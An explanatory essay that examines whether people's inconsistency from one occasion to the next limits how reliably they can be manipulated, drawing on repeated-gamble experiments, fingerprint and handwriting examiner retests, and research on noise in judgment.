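# Human inconsistency as a limit on how reliably people can be manipulated

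## What would it mean for human inconsistency to limit manipulation?

People often give different answers when offered the same choice twice. A shopper may pick the cheaper of two kettles on Monday and the more expensive one on Thursday, though neither the kettles nor the prices have changed. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, an introduction to mathematical models of such behaviour, calls the share of reversed choices substantial whether the two trials are days or minutes apart. If a person's answer can change while everything in front of her stays the same, then perhaps even a skilled manipulator can't count on getting a particular answer from her.

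The idea owes much of its appeal to a contrast with machines. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". Once training is over its developers can freeze its parameters (the weights), and the result is a fixed-weight classifier: exact computation gives the same output for the same input, every time. Such programs have a well-known weakness. An attacker can alter a picture, usually only slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, describe these adversarial examples as inputs that adversaries construct to force misclassification, and "force" is the right word here. Once an altered photograph of a cat has come back labelled "dog", the attacker can submit the same file a thousand times and collect the same mistake a thousand times. (Many AI systems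 in use add randomness of their own, so the contrast is less clean than it looks.)

A person who sees the same message twice may respond differently the second time. Responses to adversarial images are similarly inconsistent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that people who had little time to look chose the attacker's target category more often than the 50% expected by chance, but the effect was only a shift in how often they chose it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* showed that such alterations change the label far more in machines than in people. The argument from inconsistency concerns how repeatable an influence is, which is separate from its size. A weak influence might work on the same few people every time, while a strong one might work on everybody, but erratically.

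### What counts as manipulation, and what counts as reliable

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure, and adds that some theorists doubt a definition is possible. In its opening example, Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He has run out of reasons to offer her, so he turns to charm, guilt or nagging. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus for AI systems either. It compares definitions by the weight each gives to an incentive to influence people, an intent to do so, concealment, and harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the part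 of persuasion that works by bypassing the target's capacity to reason.

To ask how reliably people can be manipulated, we can define manipulation broadly as any influence aimed at a target choice, where someone wants a person to choose a particular option and does something to make that more likely. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, comes close to this definition, describing manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. The broad definition includes honest argument, advertising, default settings and bribes, and excludes only force that removes the other options, since then no choice remains. It doesn't help decide whether an influence is wrong, which is what most philosophers want a definition for. But if people's inconsistency limits influence at all, it should limit an honest doctor's influence as well as a swindler's, so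 evidence about harmless persuasion is relevant.

The reliability of an influence is then its steering rate, the share of choices that go to the option the manipulator wants. If Irving makes the same appeal to Tonya on 100 comparable occasions and she chooses what he wants on 70 of them, his steering rate with her is 70%. The rate is also 70% if he makes the appeal once to each of 100 people and 70 of them choose what he wants.

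Irving may have caused little of this. Tonya might have done X on 65 of those 100 occasions with no appeal at all, in which case his influence explains only the other five. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues compare people who talked to an AI model with people who read static information cards. The cards also favour one side, so even this baseline contains some influence. Both the raw rate and the comparison matter here. If people already made a choice 98% of the time, a steering rate of 99% would be poor evidence that anyone can steer them dependably.

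### Two towns with the same steering rate

A group's steering rate of 70% doesn't determine any one member's choice probability, which is the chance that a given person picks a given option on a given occasion. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) explains that a probability of 0.7 in the analysis of consumer demand usually means that 70% of consumers prefer the option, while in psychology and experimental economics it describes the variability of one person's choices. *Revealed Preference Theory* (2016) gives the same two interpretations of a single set of formulas. The argument from inconsistency needs the individual interpretation because it is about variation in one person's choices rather than differences between people.

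Inconsistency here means within-person variability, which is how much one person's answers to the same question differ between occasions. Between-person variation is how much the probability of making a given choice differs from one person to another. Either can produce a steering rate of 70%.

Suppose a salesman makes the same pitch in two towns. In Ashby, every resident says yes on 70% of occasions. In Barton, 70% of the residents always say yes and 30% never do. If he calls once at each door, he hears yes at about 70% of doors in both places, so he cannot tell the towns apart. Calling at more doors will not help him, but calling on the same people again will, because only Ashby's residents ever change their answers.

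| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on a single call | 70% | 70% |
| Yes on both of two calls | 49% | 70% |
| Yes once and no once | 42% | 0% |
| No on both calls | 9% | 30% |

The Ashby figures assume that a resident's second answer does not depend on her first, so the probability of two yeses is 0.7 × 0.7 and the probability of two noes is 0.3 × 0.3. The consistency rate is the share of repeated identical choices in which a person gives the same answer both times. It is 58% in Ashby and 100% in Barton.

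Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, give the general rule in a study of choices between lotteries. If everybody has the same choice probability p, the share of people who switch between two trials is 2p(1 − p). If people differ in p, the share who switch is smaller. How much smaller depends only on the spread. Write m for the average choice probability in the population and V for its variance across people; then

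share who switch = 2 × [m(1 − m) − V].

The salesman learns m from one round of calls. After a second round, he also knows what share of people switch, and he can calculate V from the two numbers. In Ashby, V is zero and 42% switch. In Barton, V is 0.21, the largest value possible with an average of 0.7, and nobody switches. Most real groups presumably lie somewhere between. For example, if half the people in a town had a choice probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the salesman would also get 70%, and 34% of the people would switch.

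Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, points out that a headache drug that works for every patient 60% of the time gives the same trial result as one that always works for 60% of patients. He complains that researchers often assume the patients who improved are a special kind of person, then look for the trait that sets them apart. In one trial he describes, 71 patients received two doses of the same drug. Eight responded to the lower dose but not the higher, which makes little sense if responding is a fixed trait but is easy to explain if it varies from day to day. His remedy is to treat the same patient several times. A company that sorted its customers into persuadable and unpersuadable after showing each of them one advertisement could be making the same mistake. Similarly, the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, but each encountered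 the material only once before giving a final stance, so the results are about group averages and cannot show how repeatable any one person's response is.

Repeating a trial is harder with persuasion than with a headache pill. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, note that repeated designs assume each treatment has worn off before the next begins, and that this may be unreasonable for psychological therapies. A sales pitch has the same problem. A resident of Ashby who hears it again may remember her last answer and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is, or she may be tired of the salesman. Kovalenko and colleagues used data from two sessions about two weeks apart, with the order of the lotteries reversed in the second, and still had to assume that people had forgotten their earlier answers. An engineer can reload a model's weights and run the same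 file again, but nobody can return a person to the state she was in when she first heard the message, so any measured inconsistency may include some real change of mind.

A choice probability also depends on what the manipulator knows. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, what a person sees in the Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen from either of two sides, depends on the picture, on internal states such as alertness and mood, and on chance. When the salesman calls on the people of Ashby, their answers may be close to random, or they may say yes whenever they have slept well, which happens on 70% of days. His past records would look the same either way. But in the second case, a salesman who knew how they had slept could time his visits so that they always said yes.

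### Three versions of the claim

For the salesman the towns are very different places to work. In Barton he can find out who says yes and call only on them, and his steering rate goes to 100%. In Ashby choosing his customers gains him nothing. Only Ashby's kind of variation, the kind inside a person, could make people as such unreliable targets. Even then, the statement that human inconsistency limits manipulation could mean any of three things:

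1. No influence on a person's choice can ever be fully reliable, however strong it is.
2. No influence of limited strength can be fully reliable.
3. No single attempt can be fully reliable, though a manipulator who makes many attempts may well succeed.

The claim that inconsistency limits all influence, however strong, requires some of a person's variability to be beyond anyone's control, such as a slip of the hand or a moment of inattention that no message or bribe can prevent. If the shopper with the kettles would take the cheaper one every time when offered £10,000 to do so, the claim is false of her. Repeating the offer could not quite prove that she would. Twenty yeses in a row would still happen about 12% of the time if her true rate were 90%, and ruling out a rate of 99.9% or less with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 in a row. Whether the claim holds therefore depends heavily on which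 model of choice is right. It might also be true but hardly matter, since a manipulator could still succeed 99.9% of the time.

Evidence that people are hard to predict does not show that their inconsistency limits manipulation. Kovalenko and colleagues argue that choice is inherently probabilistic and that this sets an intrinsic limit on how well anyone can predict it, but they are writing about choices that nobody is trying to influence. An outcome can be unpredictable when left to chance and still be easy to control, just as anyone can place a coin heads up even though nobody can predict a fair toss.

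Most manipulators have nothing like £10,000 per kettle to spend. They rely on wording, flattery and the order of the options, and the claim about limited strength applies to them. The push is the amount by which a manipulator shifts the value difference between two options. A small push may sway a shopper who hardly cares which kettle she gets and do nothing to one who cares a lot. A strong preference protects a shopper better than inconsistency does, because a perfectly consistent shopper whose preference is stronger than the push will resist it every time. Inconsistency makes the push needed to change her choice vary between occasions, so pushes that are too weak on average sometimes work and pushes that are strong enough on average sometimes fail. Any protection from this variation also shrinks if the manipulator finds a way to push harder.

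The claim about single attempts places the weakest limit on the manipulator. If the salesman calls three times in Ashby, and each answer is again independent of the others, the chance that a given resident says yes at least once is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. In Barton it stays at 70% however often he calls. If he needs a yes on all three visits, his chance per resident is 34.3% in Ashby and still 70% in Barton. So the same inconsistency can help a manipulator who needs only one yes, such as a thief who wants a password, and hinder one who needs a yes every time, such as a company that wants its customers to renew each year.

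## How often do people change their answer to the same choice?

How far inconsistency limits the salesman depends on how often his customers change their answers. Real customers may be closer to the people of Ashby, whose answers change, or to those of Barton, whose answers never do. Psychologists and economists have been measuring such changes since the 1940s, often by offering people the same pair of gambles more than once. Gambles work well for this because an experimenter can describe one completely in a few numbers (a 50% chance of £5, say) and present exactly the same one an hour or a week later.

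### Repeated gambles since 1951

Mosteller and Nogee (1951) expected people to change their answers to the same choice. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, they wanted to measure how much different sums of money were worth to a person. They assumed that someone who faced the same choice many times would choose his preferred option more than half the time, and they counted him as indifferent when he chose each option half the time.

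Camerer (1989), Hey and Orme (1994), and Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) presented pairs of gambles in random order. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) report in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* that these studies repeated a choice only once. According to Kovalenko and colleagues, people in earlier research reversed their choices 20% to 30% of the time, and close to 50% of the time on some tasks, the rate that coin-tossing would produce.

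Kovalenko and colleagues analysed data in which 142 people chose between the gambles in each of 91 pairs, once in each of two sessions. On average, people changed slightly more than 29% of their answers. More than 30% of people switched on 48 of the 91 pairs, but the gamble that most people preferred changed on only four. Switches in one direction roughly cancelled out switches in the other, so someone who looked only at the totals would have missed most of the switching.

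Asking twice can't show whether people become more consistent with practice. To test this, Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, gave people the same set of choices five times, in a new random order each time. They gave the same answer 89.8% of the time from one round to the next, and this rate generally rose over the five rounds. But people differed widely. In the 1999 working-paper version, the noise faded for some participants and stayed high for others.

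### The same gambles in the same order

When questions come in a different random order the second time, people might change an answer because of what they saw just before it. A reward of £50 may look generous after rewards of £10 to £20, and stingy after rewards above £100. A manipulator can often decide what people see first, so if context explained the reversals, he could get the same answer every time by arranging the same context.

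Spicer and colleagues tested the explanation in two experiments at the University of Warwick. In the first, 166 people saw each of 50 pairs of gambles four times. Each gamble had three possible outcomes from a list of four: losing £1, or winning £1, £3 or £5. At the end, a computer picked one of each person's 200 choices and played the chosen gamble for real money, which gave people a reason to choose what they wanted every time. They got no feedback on wins or losses until then, because it might have changed their later answers. Each person saw the pairs in one order the first and third times through, and in another order the second and fourth times.

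In three of the 50 pairs, one gamble was clearly worse than the other. The experimenters used these pairs to find people who weren't paying attention, and dropped the 11 who chose the better gamble fewer than ten times out of twelve. The other 155 people gave the same answer in 80.7% of comparisons on the remaining 47 pairs. These people were paying attention to the task, and a salesman's customers may be less attentive.

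Answers were no more consistent between blocks with the same order than between blocks with different orders. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "order makes no difference" by about 100 to 1. However, blocks with the same order were always two blocks apart, and people were less consistent the further apart two blocks were, so distance could have hidden some benefit from matching the order.

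The second experiment separated the two by varying the sequence of orders between sessions. It had only 28 people after one exclusion, but each made 900 choices over three sessions on different days within a week, and saw every pair twelve times. The gambles were more varied and came from a 2012 study by Glöckner and Pachur. Consistency averaged 76.0% over the 72 pairs analyzed, near the 79% that Glöckner and Pachur had found with a single repetition. Spicer and colleagues attributed the slight fall from their first experiment to the larger number of comparisons between distant blocks. Matching the order again made no difference, this time with a Bayes factor of about 200 to 1. Whether two blocks fell on the same day or on different days also made no difference, once the analysis allowed for the number of blocks between them.

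The order of questions is a poor explanation of why people reverse their answers. Neither experiment was preregistered, meaning that the experimenters had not published their plan of analysis in advance, but it would be hard to get Bayes factors this large in both by luck. Other parts of the context may still explain some reversals. Spicer and colleagues point out that they didn't vary feedback, and that it is probably impossible to control every outside source of noise. They call what remains internal noise, but mind-wandering and growing hunger are internal too, and neither need be random. Their results do rule out one of the easier ways for a manipulator to make people repeat their answers, which is to control the order of questions.

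### More practice, the same quality of choice

In both experiments, people became more consistent as they went on. In the first, most of the improvement came right after the opening block, in which people were still learning what the gambles were like. In the second, the improvement continued over the later blocks.

Spicer and colleagues found that people's choices became more consistent without moving closer to expected value, which is the average of a gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the first experiment, agreement with expected value fell by about 1.7 percentage points per block, and the trend was downward for 87.7% of people. In the second, it didn't reliably change. If people had settled preferences and made fewer mistakes in expressing them with practice, we might expect agreement to rise. Expected utility, which replaces each sum of money with its worth to the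 person, did no better at explaining the rise in consistency.

People seem to have been settling on simpler rules. In the first experiment, they increasingly chose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. In the second, where the two gambles in a pair no longer had the same outcomes, they increasingly chose the one whose worst outcome was less bad. Spicer and colleagues tentatively suggest that both rules are ways of playing safe. They also suggest that people may have been tired and wanted rules that took less effort. I would take fatigue seriously as an explanation, because responses got faster and, by the end of the second experiment, people were choosing the plainly better gamble slightly less often.

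Greater consistency of this kind may not protect anybody, because a seller who knew that customers were simply trying to avoid the worst outcome could write offers with a reassuring worst case and poor value otherwise. Most people also don't get to practice a decision, such as choosing a pension, twelve times in a week, so the less consistent answers from the early blocks are probably the better guide to decisions that people make once.

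### From consistency to predictability

An observer may be able to predict more than 80.7% of a person's choices even if her consistency rate is 80.7%. Suppose she chooses one of two gambles 90% of the time, and an observer who has watched her answer the same question many times always guesses that gamble. He will be right 90% of the time, but her consistency rate will be only 82%, because it compares two answers and either may be the unusual one.

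As with Ashby's 58%, her consistency rate is p² + (1 − p)² if her choice probability is p and her answers are independent. The observer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Both are easier to handle if we write d for the gap between the two probabilities, so that d is 0 for someone who might as well toss a coin and 1 for someone who never changes her answer. Then

consistency = (1 + d²) / 2

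accuracy of the guess = (1 + d) / 2.

The experiment supplies only an average consistency over many people and many pairs of gambles. An average of 80.7% means that the average of d² is 0.614. The average of d could still take a range of values, depending on how d varies, and this gives two bounds:

1. The average of d can't be greater than the square root of the average of d², which is 0.784. The observer's accuracy is therefore at most (1 + 0.784) / 2, or 89.2%.
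2. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never greater than d. The average of d is therefore at least 0.614, and the observer's accuracy is at least (1 + 0.614) / 2, or 80.7%.

Accuracy reaches 89.2% if everybody has the same d on every pair, which means that a little noise affects every choice and each person gives her usual answer 89.2% of the time. It drops to 80.7% if people never change their answer in 61.4% of cases and pick either option with equal probability in the other 38.6%.

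Four answers to each question are enough to distinguish noise spread evenly across questions from noise concentrated in questions that people answer at random. People would split two against two on about 5.6% of the questions in the first case and about 14.5% in the second. The truth must lie somewhere between, because Spicer and colleagues found that people were more consistent on some pairs than on others, which rules out a perfectly even spread.

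The same calculation gives a range for each of the other experiments.

| Experiment | Times each pair appeared | Consistency rate | Accuracy of guessing the more frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey (adjacent rounds only) | 5 | 89.8% | 89.8% to 94.6% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | 4 | 80.7% | 80.7% to 89.2% |
| Glöckner and Pachur | 2 | 79% | 79% to 88% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | 12 | 76.0% | 76.0% to 86.1% |
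| Kovalenko and colleagues | 2 | about 71% | 71% to 82% |

All of these rates are well above Ashby's 58% and well below Barton's 100%. The last column gives the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, given the variability in the data, without helpful information about the particular occasion.

Kovalenko and colleagues fitted two mathematical models to each person's choices in the first session and used them to predict the second. The models were right 73% and 74% of the time, two or three points better than guessing that everyone would repeat their earlier answer, which would have been right about 71% of the time. The researchers think an intrinsic limit on prediction explains the small gain. They may be right, but their reversal rate is also compatible with a ceiling of up to 82%, in which case a better model could still gain eight points.

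The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent. If people remember their earlier answers, the consistency rate would be inflated, and both bounds on the observer's accuracy would be too high. Consistency is lower between distant blocks, which suggests that nearby answers are linked, whether through memory or through a slow drift in what people want.

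### Do people reverse only when they are indifferent?

People may change their answers only when they don't care which option they get. If so, inconsistency would be a weak defence against manipulation, because it would occur only in choices that a very small push could change.

If a person chooses one thing and soon afterwards chooses the other, we can always say that she was indifferent between them. Davidson and Marschak considered this reading in 1959 and warned that in practice it "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". It can explain any single reversal after the fact, so we can test it only by checking whether all of a person's supposed ties are consistent with each other. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and also between B and C, should be indifferent between A and C.

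In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, a University of Bonn working paper, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose a lottery from each of 15 menus. Each menu offered two to four lotteries from a set of seven, and everyone saw every menu five times. The researchers then pooled each person's five answers to each menu. If someone chose one lottery three times and another twice, they treated her as liking both equally. They then checked whether a single ranking, with ties allowed, could explain each person's choices across all 15 menus.

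A ranking that allowed ties fit the choices of 80 people, or 26%. Of these, 34 needed no ties. The other 46 fit only because the test allowed for indifference, so indifference explains some reversals that would otherwise look like noise or error. But it explained the choices of only about one in six of the 274 people who didn't fit a strict ranking. A single slip among 75 choices can be enough to fail the test, so many of the remaining 228 people may have been nearly consistent, but indifference doesn't explain their slips.

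On the nine menus with two lotteries, people chose one lottery the first time and the other the fifth time in 494 cases, about 18% of the total. At the end of the session, Dohmen and Gerasimou also showed people these menus again and asked which lottery they now preferred, if any, without telling them which they had chosen first. People named their later choice in 71% of cases and their earlier choice in 25.5%, and said they didn't know in 3.5%. Indifferent people should have had no reason to favour the later choice. Some may have named it because they remembered it slightly better, and "I don't know" doesn't mean quite the same as "I don't mind". Still, most of these people seem to have changed their minds or corrected a mistake.

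People in this experiment also became more coherent with practice. The share whose choices fitted some version of expected utility theory rose from 24% in the first round to 40% in the last. Practice brought people no closer to expected utility in the Warwick experiments, but the two teams measured different things. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether all of a person's choices in a round were compatible with any expected-utility ranking, while Spicer and colleagues fitted one ranking to each person and counted how often she followed it. Someone who increasingly chose the safer option could pass the Bonn test, because her choices fitted a very cautious ranking, while following the single ranking fitted to all her choices less and less often. Caution was common in the Bonn experiment, where 52 of the 53 people who followed expected utility theory throughout were averse to risk.

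### From gambles to groceries

Every rate in the table comes from gambles for small stakes, so the rates may not apply directly to the things people are usually pressured to buy. Choosing between gambles on paper barely changes a person's situation, but someone who had curry on Monday may want something else on Tuesday because she has just had curry. Wanting variety would make people look less consistent about food than about gambles, while habit and brand loyalty would make them look more consistent.

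Shoppers can also leave without choosing anything, but Kovalenko and colleagues' participants could not. Dohmen and Gerasimou did let people put off a decision, at the risk of a small fee, and cite three earlier studies in which people chose more consistently when they weren't forced to choose. Their own participants put off only about 2% of decisions, but 192 of the 486 deferrals came from one menu, which offered two complicated lotteries with low and equal expected values. Twenty people refused to choose from that menu all five times, so they were perfectly consistent, but a salesman who needed them to pick either lottery would have failed.

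## How much do the same person's judgments vary between occasions?

A judgment is an attempt to get something right, such as a homeowner's estimate of how likely a flood is, whereas a choice between two kettles may only express a taste. Someone selling flood insurance may find it easier to change the homeowner's estimate than to argue about the purchase, because she may well buy the policy once she thinks floods are common. People who judge for a living are targets too. A forger needs a handwriting expert to accept a signature, and someone selling a house may want a surveyor to value it generously. How reliably they can get what they want depends partly on whether the expert would judge the same case the same way twice. Researchers have tested this by giving experts cases they had already judged.

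### Bias, noise and occasion noise

The best-known account of such variation is *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Its central equation divides the error in a set of judgments into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose a house is worth £300,000, and a firm's surveyors value it at £310,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000. With errors measured in thousands of pounds, the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 10² + 20² = 500. Removing the bias would reduce it to 400, while removing the noise would reduce it to 100. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* quotes Kahneman calling this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, since everyone already accepts that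 bias is a serious problem.

Noise can be divided further. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives a medical example, in which cancer doctors outline on a scan the area that they want to treat with radiation. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than another, which is level noise. Doctors may also differ in how they respond to particular types of tumour, which is pattern noise. Some of these patterns are stable. The rest is occasion noise, the variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or time pressure. So

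noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Only occasion noise, the variation in a person's judgments of the same case at different times, makes that person an undependable target. Level noise and stable patterns are consistent differences between people, so a manipulator can learn them and choose whom to target. A seller, for example, can find out which surveyor usually gives high valuations, or favours Victorian terraces, and hire that one. That surveyor's valuation of the same house can still vary from one occasion to another.

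The most famous figure from *Noise* measures how much different people's judgments of the same case vary. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was around 55%. This doesn't show whether any one underwriter would have set a different price a month later. Kahneman told Nesterak that he and his co-authors were mainly interested in differences between individuals, and that noise within one person was "very confusing".

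### The same fingerprints seven months later

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured how often fingerprint examiners contradict themselves. They gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had judged about seven months earlier, without mentioning that the pairs were repeats. Each pair had a print like those found at crime scenes and a cleaner one from a known person. Examiners could decide that the two prints came from the same finger (an identification) or from different fingers (an exclusion), or that they couldn't draw a conclusion.

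| First decision | Number retested | Same decision again | Changed to no conclusion | Changed to the opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 265 | 236 (89.1%) | 20 | 9 |
| Correct exclusion | 470 | 426 (90.6%) | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong exclusion | 226 | 68 (30.1%) | 111 | 47 |

Examiners repeated about nine in ten of their correct conclusions, although the researchers had picked difficult pairs. They repeated fewer than a third of their wrong exclusions. The researchers also retested four of the six false identifications from the original test, and examiners repeated none of them. Someone who has seen an examiner make a mistake can't expect her to repeat it, the way an attacker who has fooled a fixed-weight classifier can expect to fool it again.

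However, nobody was trying to cause these mistakes, and the researchers had designed the test to minimize outside influence. Chance mistakes should seldom recur, but a deliberate deception might produce mistakes that recur more often. Some of the examiners' mistakes did have lasting causes. Examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs overall, but when one examiner had wrongly excluded a pair, the chance that another would do the same was about 19%, presumably because some pairs are misleading. The chance that the same examiner would repeat the mistake was 30%. Someone who wanted a wrong exclusion would therefore do better if he knew which prints and which examiner had produced one before, but he would still fail 70% of the time.

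A second judgment can reduce error. Ulery and colleagues estimate that if examiners rechecked all their own exclusions months later, the rate of uncaught wrong exclusions would fall from 8.8% to 2.7%, or to 1.7% if a colleague did the checking. The error equation gives a similar result for numerical estimates. Averaging two independent estimates from one person halves the square of her occasion noise but doesn't reduce the effect of her stable habits, while averaging estimates from two people reduces both. Neither method removes a manipulator's influence if it pushes both estimates in the same direction, because that influence is then part of the bias term in the equation.

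Most of the changed decisions were on cases where examiners disagreed with each other. Examiners had all originally agreed on whether to make an identification for 257 of the 389 matching pairs, and decisions changed on only two of these, but on 44 of the other 132. Examiners also repeated only 69% of identifications they had called difficult, compared with 92% of the rest. Ulery and colleagues think much of the variation comes from having to give a definite answer in borderline cases.

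The long gap between tests explains little of this variation. When fingerprint examiners decided whether a print was good enough to identify anyone, they repeated 92.2% of their decisions after about a week and 89.7% after seven months. If their standards had drifted slowly, we'd expect a bigger difference.

### Finer scales and matters of taste

Handwriting examiners repeated their own conclusions less often. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners judged some sets of handwriting samples twice, typically with about 70 other sets in between. They gave exactly the same conclusion in 68% of 620 repetitions and came within one category of it in 92%. Only 1% of the repetitions went from one extreme to the other, so most of the inconsistency was about how strongly to state a conclusion. This would hinder a forger who needed an expert to say that a signature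 was definitely genuine more than one who only needed to avoid a definite finding of forgery.

Film ratings vary in much the same way, although they have no correct answer. Jasberg and Sizov (2019), in *Computational Approaches to Access Probabilistic Population Codes for Higher Cognition an Decision-Making*, asked 67 people to watch film and television trailers and rate five of them on five occasions. They included five other trailers to make earlier ratings harder to remember. People gave a trailer the same rating all five times in 35% of cases, two different ratings in 50%, and three or more in 15%.

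The 35% figure makes people look more erratic than they were, because giving the same answer five times in a row is a demanding test. Someone who gives her usual rating 81% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give it all five times only about 35% of the time (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). So if everyone varied equally, an observer who knew a person's usual rating could predict about four in five of her ratings, close to what the experiments with gambles suggested for choices.

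### Is occasion noise only a small part of the noise?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively suggest that stable differences in how people judge usually make up the largest part of noise, and that occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments between occasions, is often a small part. If they are right, judges disagree mostly because of these stable differences, and any one judge could still be manipulated reliably.

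The fingerprint study points the other way. On pairs from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. The formula for Ashby and Barton applies here too, if m is now the average probability of an exclusion for a given pair of prints and V is the variance of that probability across examiners. One examiner disagrees with herself with probability 2 × [m(1 − m) − V], while two different examiners disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). Because the first is about 70% of the second, V is about 30% of m(1 − m). Stable differences between examiners therefore account for about 30% of the noise in these answers, and occasion noise for about 70%.

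The 70% depends partly on treating each answer as a yes or a no, which turns a small change in a borderline case into a complete reversal. If examiners instead weigh the evidence on a continuous scale, with normally distributed variation, the same result in an evenly split case implies that occasion noise is about 55% of the total. Fingerprint examiners also share methods and categories, which probably keeps the stable differences between them small. By contrast, Kahneman and his co-authors expect the noise in asylum rulings to come mainly from differences in how strict the judges are. The share of occasion noise may vary too much between professions for any general ranking to be useful.

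A much larger study of grant applications doesn't settle how much the same reviewer's judgments vary between occasions. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, each with a score from 1 to 7. They measured how far each score was from the average for its application. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in this distance, and the applications accounted for 24.1%, while 55.2% remained unexplained. They conclude that training or replacing reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement.

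Reviewers may still have stable habits, because the distance ignores direction. If half the reviewers were always half a point too harsh and the rest always half a point too generous, all would be roughly the same distance from the average, and the analysis could miss the difference between them. The unexplained part also combines stable reactions to particular kinds of application with occasion noise. To separate the two, a funder would have to give reviewers the same application again after they had forgotten their first score.

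Critics have also attacked the book's evidence. The blog post *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al* endorses Sood's complaint that the book's recommendations rely on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. Kahneman told Nesterak that the book was "premature in a way", since he had worked on the idea for six or seven years and would have liked twenty. Its ranking of the types of noise is therefore best treated as a conjecture. But older research does support the importance of inconsistency. According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025), studies that separate the quality of people's information from how consistently they use it typically find that inconsistency harms judgments more than cognitive bias does.

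A different objection is that variability can be useful. A letter in *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) compares it to planting several kinds of conifer so that no single disease can kill them all. This argument is about differences between people, which may stop one trick from working on everybody but don't protect the people it does work on.

### Does a person who falls for a trick today fall for it next month?

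Manipulators often exploit known biases. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number, and in framing, people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Experiments usually measure the average effect on a group, but a manipulator may want to find the most susceptible people and go back to them. This works only if the same people are susceptible each time.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, examined this question for seven tests of attention and related abilities. In the Stroop task, for example, people have to name the colour of a word's ink while the word itself spells a different colour, and the mismatch slows them down. The effect is so dependable that a project in which several laboratories repeated the same experiments found it every time. Hedge and his colleagues tested 154 students in two sessions about three weeks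 apart, with hundreds of trials per task in each session. They then calculated the reliability of each person's score:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Reliability is 1 if everyone's score stays the same, and close to 0 if a person's first score doesn't help predict the second. The slowing in the Stroop task had a reliability of 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. The flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, had reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.57. A questionnaire about impulsiveness was more reliable, at 0.70 to 0.91.

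One task used large letters made up of small ones. People usually recognise the large letter faster than the small ones. This advantage was robust and of similar average size in both sessions, but its reliability was zero, meaning that someone with an unusually large advantage in the first session was no more likely than anyone else to have one in the second.

A trick can work consistently even when a test of people's susceptibility to it has low reliability, because reliability measures how well a test tells people apart. Suppose that mentioning a high asking price raises surveyors' valuations by £20,000 on average. The average effect on each surveyor varies between surveyors with a standard deviation of £1,000, and the effect on any one surveyor varies from day to day with a standard deviation of £4,000. In thousands of pounds, reliability is 1² / (1² + 4²), or about 0.06. The seller has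 almost no chance of finding out which surveyor is most susceptible, but he doesn't need to, because the trick almost always raises the valuation. An effect of zero would be nearly five standard deviations below the average.

Suppose the trick always adds £40,000 to the valuations of half the surveyors and never affects the other half. The average effect is still £20,000 and reliability is 1, even though the trick fails with half of them. Low reliability is therefore poor evidence that people are hard to manipulate, because it can mean that a trick works erratically or that it works almost equally well on everyone.

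The real data show the same thing on a smaller scale. In the first group of students, the measurement error was 15 milliseconds for the flanker effect and 24 for plain response times when all the arrows agreed. Yet the effect's reliability was only 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the plain response times. Working backwards from the formula, and leaving out the variance between sessions, gives a standard deviation between people of about 40 milliseconds for general speed but only about 12 for the flanker effect. The effect is the difference between two response times, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the difference between fast and slow people.

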